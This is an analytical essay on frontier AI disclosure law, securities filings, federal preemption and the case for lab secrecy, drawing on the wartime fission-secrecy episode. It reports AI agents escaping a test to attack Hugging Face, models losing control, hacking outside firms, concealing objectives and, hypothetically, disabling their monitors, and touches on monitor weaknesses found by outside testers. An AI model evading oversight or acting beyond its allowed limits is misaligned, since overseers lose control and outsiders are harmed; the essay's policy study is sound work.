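The labs have less freedom over what they disclose than over how they guard their information. California and the European Union now require them to report certain facts about their most capable models, and New York will do so from January 2027. Securities law has led to further disclosures, although it was not written for AI. But the state laws may not last, because the Trump administration wants to replace them with a single federal policy.

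### Three laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The law's text, listed in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and responds to incidents. With each new model, the company must also summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card.

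The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments in March 2026 brought the act close to California's law. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California, and its Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

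The EU AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union to publish a summary of its training data. The company must also document the model's design, training method and computation. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation, so European officials can see much of what the labs no longer publish. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate and secure those models and report serious incidents.

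A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though both must still obey the act.

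| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; extra duties for systemic risk |
| For the public | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Much the same | Training-data summary; under the Code, some safety summaries |
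| For officials only | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement about the company | Technical documentation on request; full safety reports; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
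| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* is the source for the New York penalty. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes, and 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. A lab that wanted to hide something embarrassing would have much more to fear from the EU than from California, unless California could prove a very large number of violations.

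The American threshold may also miss important models. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below it. If California counts computation the same way, SB 53 did not require a report on those models, though Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. The company would still need a framework if it had trained, or begun to train, any model above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition.

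### Risks from internal use

SB 53 requires a lab to publish less about a model it uses only internally than about one it sells. Suppose a lab has an unreleased model running its experiments, and tests suggest that the model could switch off the software that monitors it. The lab's public framework must explain how the lab manages the risk of a model circumventing oversight. But the lab doesn't have to publish a report on this model until it makes the model available for outsiders to use, which it may never do.

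The lab must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the lab chooses. The full assessment stays with the lab. The office may show the summary only to staff "with a specific need to know", the same rule that governments apply to classified files, and nobody can get the summary through a public records request.

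Confidential reporting lets a lab warn officials about a weakness before fixing it, without alerting attackers. But the officials then depend on the lab's own account. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks if no outsider can check its report. It still considers the incentives to mislead weak, because regulators can hold a published framework against a company whose safety claims later prove false. Regulators can do this only if someone finds out what happened inside the lab.

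The paper suggests that labs publish redacted versions of the confidential summaries, which would take little extra work. It also notes that METR has since published a report on these risks, for which four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest internal models. SB 53 would not have required this access, because it only makes companies describe how they use outside evaluators.

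Employees are the other check on secrecy, but SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't use contracts or retaliation to stop these employees from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if they work on a closed project. An engineer outside this group who happens to notice a problem must rely on California's older whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't protect either group for talking to a journalist.

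### What a lab may black out

SB 53 allows a company to redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. For example, a lab that removed a page about its network defenses would have to say that it had cut details of its security controls and explain why.

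The company has to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. No official approves redactions in advance, and the company doesn't automatically send the state the full text. Readers of Anthropic's August risk report could see that the company had cut caveats to some of its security controls, but they couldn't judge whether the redactions were necessary.

SB 53's national security exception gives a private company a power that resembles classification, without the formal authority an official would need. A lab's own lawyers can withhold a passage on national security grounds. The passage doesn't become a state secret, so the company can publish it later, but the public has no panel to appeal to.

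California's officials must also protect company secrets. Their annual summary of incidents must not compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, and the attorney general must "strongly consider" such risks before passing an incident report to the legislature or the federal government. European officials have a similar duty of confidentiality, and the Code lets companies remove sensitive commercial information from the summaries they publish.

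Under AB 2013, a separate California law, companies can disclose very little without redacting anything. Since January 2026, the law has required developers to publish a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines the first responses. OpenAI listed publicly available data, data from partners, and information that users and human trainers provide or generate, a description that would fit nearly any chatbot. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, though it admitted that it might be training on copyrighted material and consumer information.

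xAI went to court over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and that its rivals could use the disclosures as a "roadmap" to its methods. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. xAI's objection would be stronger if the state demanded exact datasets and proportions. A rival learns almost nothing from OpenAI's description, and neither does an author who wants to know whether OpenAI used her book.

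### The first year

The largest labs had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, as the legislature acknowledged in the law. The main change is that labs can now be penalized for breaking the promises in their frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute gives labs an incentive to make their promises vaguer.

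Labs can also change their promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its safety framework within 30 days. That rule addresses undisclosed framework changes, which *Silent Revision* (2026) studies at frontier developers. Developers don't have to announce smaller edits, and they initially decide which changes are material.

There is no public count of the incidents that labs have reported to California. The state has a confidential reporting portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the state's first annual summary is not due until January 2027 and will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. New York will have nothing to report before its law takes effect. The European Commission has been able to impose fines only since August, so there is little evidence of how it will use that power. No one seems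 to have counted redactions either.

The best evidence about incidents comes from a lawsuit. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and sued in November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

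If those figures are right, the public knew about roughly a third of the incidents, and the attorney general learned the total only by investigating. The state alleges that OpenAI even then refused to give detailed information about all of them, supplying public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial.

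SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four parts. Two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires catastrophic harm. Hugging Face said the attackers accessed five customer datasets, which is far less serious than any of those harms. The fourth part covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behavior. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether the test was also designed to elicit an escape.

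The heading of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, since an unfair competition claim can rest on a violation of another law. But Bonta didn't need a transparency law to bring the case. Older laws against misleading the public also apply to AI companies, regardless of how much computation a model took to train.

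Private groups have used the same approach, because only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, among others. Its footnotes cite the New York Times, the BBC and ABC News for these cases. For incidents like these, the press has so far been a better public source than California's reporting system, which by design publishes nothing about individual cases.

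### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). To sell them, it had to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Its finances and computing plans, which labs normally keep from competitors, became public within weeks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended filing gave third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and $895.4 billion in computing commitments. SB 53 would not have revealed any of these figures.

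The filing also discusses safety. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks. Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, and that misaligned behavior could undermine this work. It added that models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". SB 53 requires only confidential reports to the state on a closely related subject, though those reports would summarize an actual assessment, while the filing describes what could happen.

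Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Nolan thought it contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Both can be right, because a company that lists every danger to protect itself from lawsuits has little reason to say how likely each one is.

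Securities law is easier to enforce than SB 53 in one respect, because shareholders can sue over false or misleading statements without waiting for an attorney general. The duty to disclose also continues after a company sells its shares to the public. A listed company must publish results every quarter and disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material to investors. If someone stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, the company would find it hard to argue that the theft was immaterial. The US attorney general can delay such a disclosure to protect national security or public safety.

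But the law protects investors, and some dangers to the public do not threaten profits. It also reveals less about a lab inside a much larger company. Alphabet and Meta have published accounts for years, yet a failed safety test at Google DeepMind could be serious without affecting Alphabet's results. Investors also have little use for a training method, so the law does not require companies to disclose algorithmic secrets.

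### The threat of federal override

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He specified that the list should include laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

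An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. That takes Congress, a court ruling or a valid federal regulation. Congress has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Supporters of federal override argue that companies should not have to satisfy fifty legislatures, and that a danger to the whole country is a federal responsibility. A federal agency could also hire specialists and see classified intelligence, which California's Office of Emergency Services generally can't. The first argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because New York rewrote its act to resemble California's law, SB 53. SB 53 also lets the office accept reports filed under an equally strict federal rule in place of its own, so Congress could spare labs from reporting incidents twice without abolishing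 the state law.

Opponents fear that Congress would replace the state duties with something weaker. The government's framework for testing frontier models is voluntary and unpublished, so it would be a poor substitute. Whether they are right depends on what a federal law would contain. A bill with independent inspections and larger fines might be worth the loss of SB 53, whose penalties are small and whose definitions leave out many incidents.

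A member of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives its full name as the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Independent evaluation would fill the largest gap in SB 53, but it would not necessarily tell the public more. The paper cites an October Reuters report on a fight over how much of such reviews should become public.

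Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025 while saying it would prefer a federal standard. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

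Anthropic can argue that a court hearing is the kind of safeguard missing from the June export order, which shut down two of its models by private letter. But a government that must prove imminent catastrophe needs very good information about the model, and the developer has most of it. A high standard of proof would work better with strong disclosure duties, including those state law already imposes.

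The federal government can also limit SB 53 without new legislation, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a Pentagon contract barred a lab from discussing a model's failures in military use, California might be unable to require a report on them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

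### Who learns what

The laws do more for officials than for the public, and they do little about the secrets that labs keep from competitors.

| Information | The public | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nothing | The European Commission can demand access to test a model; no routine access in California or New York |
| Training methods and computation | Almost nothing | Documentation on request in the EU; no routine reports in the two states |
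| Training data | Vague summaries | More detail in the EU |
| Tests for catastrophic risk | Summaries with each new model | Fuller reports in the EU |
| Risks from internal use | The lab's general procedures | Regular summaries in California, and in New York from 2027 |
| Incidents | Anonymized totals in California from 2027 | Individual reports, if the incident meets the definition |
| Finances and computing plans | Detailed, if the company is listed and they matter to investors | The same filings |
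| Effects on jobs | Nothing | No routine reports |

The gaps in the first two rows are mostly deliberate. Lawmakers accepted that labs have good reasons to keep weights and methods from rivals and spies. The gap in the last row is harder to defend on those grounds. If OpenAI shelved a sound study of job losses, none of the three laws would oblige it to publish the study or show it to a regulator, because they deal mainly with catastrophic harms, which don't include unemployment.

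The transparency laws are weakest when officials receive information they can't pass on, or never receive it because a lab decides that an incident doesn't meet the definition. California's totals may show that labs reported 12 incidents in a year without identifying the lab that had 11 of them. That number would not help a customer choose between two models, and a legislator would have to ask the emergency office for more information.

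Even so, no equivalent laws apply to classified programs. A defense agency that tests a secret weapon doesn't have to publish a safety framework, summarize the results or explain on its website why it changed its procedures. Congress requires the government to publish its total spending on national intelligence each year, but that figure reveals far less than Anthropic had to tell its investors. Historians can request old files, and congressional committees can question officials behind closed doors. Under SB 53, by contrast, a large lab must publish its risk summary by the day it releases a covered model, and it breaks state law if it knowingly misleads the public about what the tests found.

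## Does the secrecy make AI development safer?

Transparency laws are based on the assumption that outsiders can help make AI safer if they know about its dangers. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that secrecy about weights and training methods makes AI safer, because spies who stole these secrets would erase the American lead. A lead of one to two years would give a lab time for precautions, such as an extra six months of research on controlling a superhuman AI, but with a lead of only one or two months, it would have to race ahead without them.

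The argument for keeping any particular piece of information secret has four premises:

1. The information would help someone do serious harm or gain a decisive advantage.
2. Rivals would not soon discover it by themselves.
3. The lab's controls keep it from them.
4. Secrecy prevents more harm than outside scrutiny would have prevented.

The argument fails if any of these is false. Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the effort by physicists to keep nuclear fission research from Nazi Germany.

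### The physicists' secret

In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, learned that a neutron could split a uranium atom. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based partly on the physicists' letters, describes Szilard's campaign to stop the publication of such results. Under the plan, physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately.

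Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought it would be difficult or impossible to hide important results from military experts. Even so, he drafted a letter asking his institute to check with him before publishing.

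The plan failed when Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join. They had heard about the plan only from two refugees without much standing, and they expected competitors to publish anyway. A mistaken news release had also made them think that Americans had already announced the main finding. In April 1939 the team published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy.

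American physicists censored themselves in the summer of 1940, as France fell. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists, which decided what to withhold without government involvement. The physicists withheld a paper that described the easiest route to an atomic bomb, though its author didn't realize it. But another team had just published its discovery of the first step on that route because it hadn't seen the connection to fission.

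### Did secrecy mislead the Germans?

The physicists' best-known success concerned graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard begged Fermi not to publish the figure, which angered Fermi, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured a much higher absorption. The Germans gave up on graphite and tried to use heavy water, which they never had enough of.

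Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Aschenbrenner goes further, writing that Bothe's uncorrected error sent the German project down a wrong path that "ultimately doomed" it.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this account. It recalculates Bothe's results with modern data and finds that the German graphite was unsuitable because it contained more boron than any graphite Fermi had considered. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940. The Americans succeeded with graphite only after they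 found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

If Park and colleagues are right, the Germans would have learned from Fermi's figure that pure carbon worked, but they would still have needed a source of it. They might have looked harder for one while there was time. *New report* (2015), a summary of historical research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because the project was far behind for other reasons.

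Secrecy may have hurt the Germans too. Their army distributed research reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe apparently never learned directly that Hanle had found the boron.

### How long does a secret last?

A method for making AI models is like Fermi's graphite figure in that it is useful only to someone with the right materials, in this case chips. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. The case for guarding weights is therefore stronger than the case for guarding Fermi's figure.

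The case for guarding methods depends more on how soon rivals would find them. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a broad index of capability, according to Epoch AI. So far, then, the labs' secrecy has given them a lead of months. Rivals may have easily found equivalent methods on their own, or the labs' controls may have failed to stop them from copying the closed models through distillation.

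In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck Shlegeris doubts that the labs have much "secret sauce". One exception is OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company kept secret for about ten months. Shlegeris considers its method very important for both capabilities and safety.

A lead of a few months could still matter if a lab used the time for safety. OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and Anthropic says it delayed training a recent model to improve security. A lead makes such pauses easier, but a company can also use it to build the next model sooner.

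### When publication helps defenders

Software companies often publish details of security flaws because publication gets the flaws fixed. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when this reasoning applies to AI research. The benefit to attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether a good fix exists and how easily it can spread.

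Software flaws are usually easy to fix, since a company can write a patch in weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often similarly hard to fix because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone, and no software update can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

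Their conclusion may need adjusting for 2026, when one of the main worries is hacking, for which fixes do exist. But AI has made those fixes riskier to publish. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. This favors telling defenders first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, and telling the public once users have the fix.

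Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will publish anyway, which was part of Joliot's reasoning. They say researchers should ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is good advice when others might cooperate, but a lab can't expect a hostile state to follow the same policy.

The analysis covers only deliberate misuse by outsiders. It leaves out how openness helps hold labs accountable, which matters most when the danger comes from a lab's own model.

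### Models that stay inside

An internal-only model is a model that a company uses but does not offer to outsiders. Every new model starts this way while staff test it, which can improve safety. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4 before releasing it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) suggests society could use such a delay to prepare, for instance by letting security firms repair software before criminals get the same tools.

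The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. It doesn't explain how it reached that figure, but Shlegeris independently guessed that working inside a lab was as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The gap may grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers clearly addressed whether labs would release models capable of AI research. Half expected labs to keep these models to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release.

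The institute argues that government rules mostly don't cover these models. The early-access framework in Executive Order 14409 mainly concerns models that a company plans to release, and the June export order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Some reports suggested that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos later that month. If so, its foreign employees could lawfully have used the successor even while the order barred them from the weaker Mythos 5. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds more generally that most legal duties start at release. California's confidential reports on internal use are a partial exception.

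The institute wants companies to give the government access to each new model, or regular reports on it, as soon as it surpasses their previous best. That would help officials prepare for new hacking abilities, but it would not inform the public.

An unreleased model can also harm people outside the company. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's models hacked three companies in tests that lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions. A lab has reason to switch off safeguards when measuring how well a model can hack, but the safety of people outside the lab then depends entirely on keeping the model isolated.

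By November, many employees at the two companies doubted that their strongest models could ever be released safely. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future models internal, and people there also debated whether to train new ones at all.

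The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common this view is. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, proposes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) that no lab may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for 90 days. The public could then find problems before the model shaped the next one. But if the employees are right, criminals would have access during those 90 days too. A lab could avoid that risk by not releasing the model, but then it couldn't use the model to build the next one, and that restriction may be the rule's main benefit.

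### The case against training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a lab to build AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task and hide it for months. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether it was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Nobody else could correct their mistakes, and if they judged the system correctly, they would have extraordinary power.

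Kokotajlo once thought openness would make the race worse, but now believes that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening despite the secrecy. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If AI secrecy works the same way, it will prevent scrutiny but not espionage.

He would still keep weights from terrorists. He wants labs to publish their internal models' test scores and their reasons for thinking the models safe, and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. That access is the riskiest part of the plan. If one researcher in a thousand had bad intentions, the monitoring would have to catch at least ten people using the lab's strongest model. Publishing the scores is safer, though it could still speed up competitors. *What Should Frontier AI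 Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that if a lab revealed a large shift of computing power toward internal use, its rivals might feel compelled to do the same.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, raises the same two fears as Kokotajlo. A model that secretly pursued its own goals could gain access and resources while doing a lab's research, and a company could accumulate enough power to threaten democracy before anyone outside noticed. The report acknowledged having little evidence about how labs treated internal models, but the incidents of 2026 have since provided some.

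Their remedy is more limited than Kokotajlo's. Before using a model internally, a lab would describe the model's capabilities, test results and safety measures to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. This would leak less to rivals than his remedy, but Kokotajlo expects the White House to help a lab keep its secret. Anyone who agrees with him will want at least some of the information to reach the public.

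Outside testers find problems that labs miss. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new weaknesses. Rein had confidential access, so a lab can get some of the benefit of outside scrutiny without publishing everything. But someone still has to tell the public whether the lab fixed the weaknesses.

### Which secrets are worth keeping?

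The four premises hold for some kinds of information much better than for others.

| Information | What a rival or attacker gains | What scrutiny loses if the lab hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A finished model, ready to run | Little, if independent testers can use the model on the lab's machines |
| Training methods | Cheaper or better models, until it finds the methods itself | Usually little, except for methods meant to make models safe |
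| Capabilities | Perhaps a reason to work faster | Warning of new dangers and time to prepare |
| Incidents | Little, once the lab has fixed the flaw | Evidence of whether the safeguards work |
| Safety results | Little, apart from working attacks and details of the monitoring | A chance to find mistakes and repeat the tests |

Hiding weights prevents academics from studying the inside of the strongest models. A lab can reduce this problem by letting a few academics work on its premises. Hiding an incident would be much harder to make up for, since nobody can ask about an event they don't know happened.

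The case for secrecy varies among training methods. Shlegeris thinks most changes in model design have mattered little for understanding the risks. He thinks outsiders most lack detail about how labs train models to behave and what goes wrong when they do. Publishing the general approach to this training should rarely help an attacker, but publishing the exact design of a monitoring system might help a model or a hacker avoid it.

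Disclosure is difficult when a safety result reveals a capability. Suppose an internal model doing a routine programming job exploits an unknown flaw in a widely used program to switch off the software that monitors it. The lab should report the flaw privately to the program's maker and withhold the details until users have installed the fix. It can show outside testers how the monitoring failed, under a confidentiality agreement. But it can announce immediately that the model disabled its monitoring. Labs already advertise that their models can find such flaws, so rivals would learn very little from the announcement.

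Sometimes just revealing that something is possible is dangerous. In 1939, Joliot's team published evidence that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and that was enough to set governments to work, even without a bomb design. A lab could face a similar choice about what to publish if a safety test showed that its model could guide an amateur to a dangerous virus by a method nobody had thought possible. Even a vague announcement might tell a terrorist group what to try.

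A delay would be justified then, but the lab shouldn't decide its length alone, because the same result might embarrass the company or hold up a product. Breit's committee is a partial precedent. Its members were scientists from several institutions, they passed sensitive papers to a limited number of researchers who needed them, and Breit expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates. A lab could give its result to a regulator and to other labs' safety teams, and let them help decide when to make it public.
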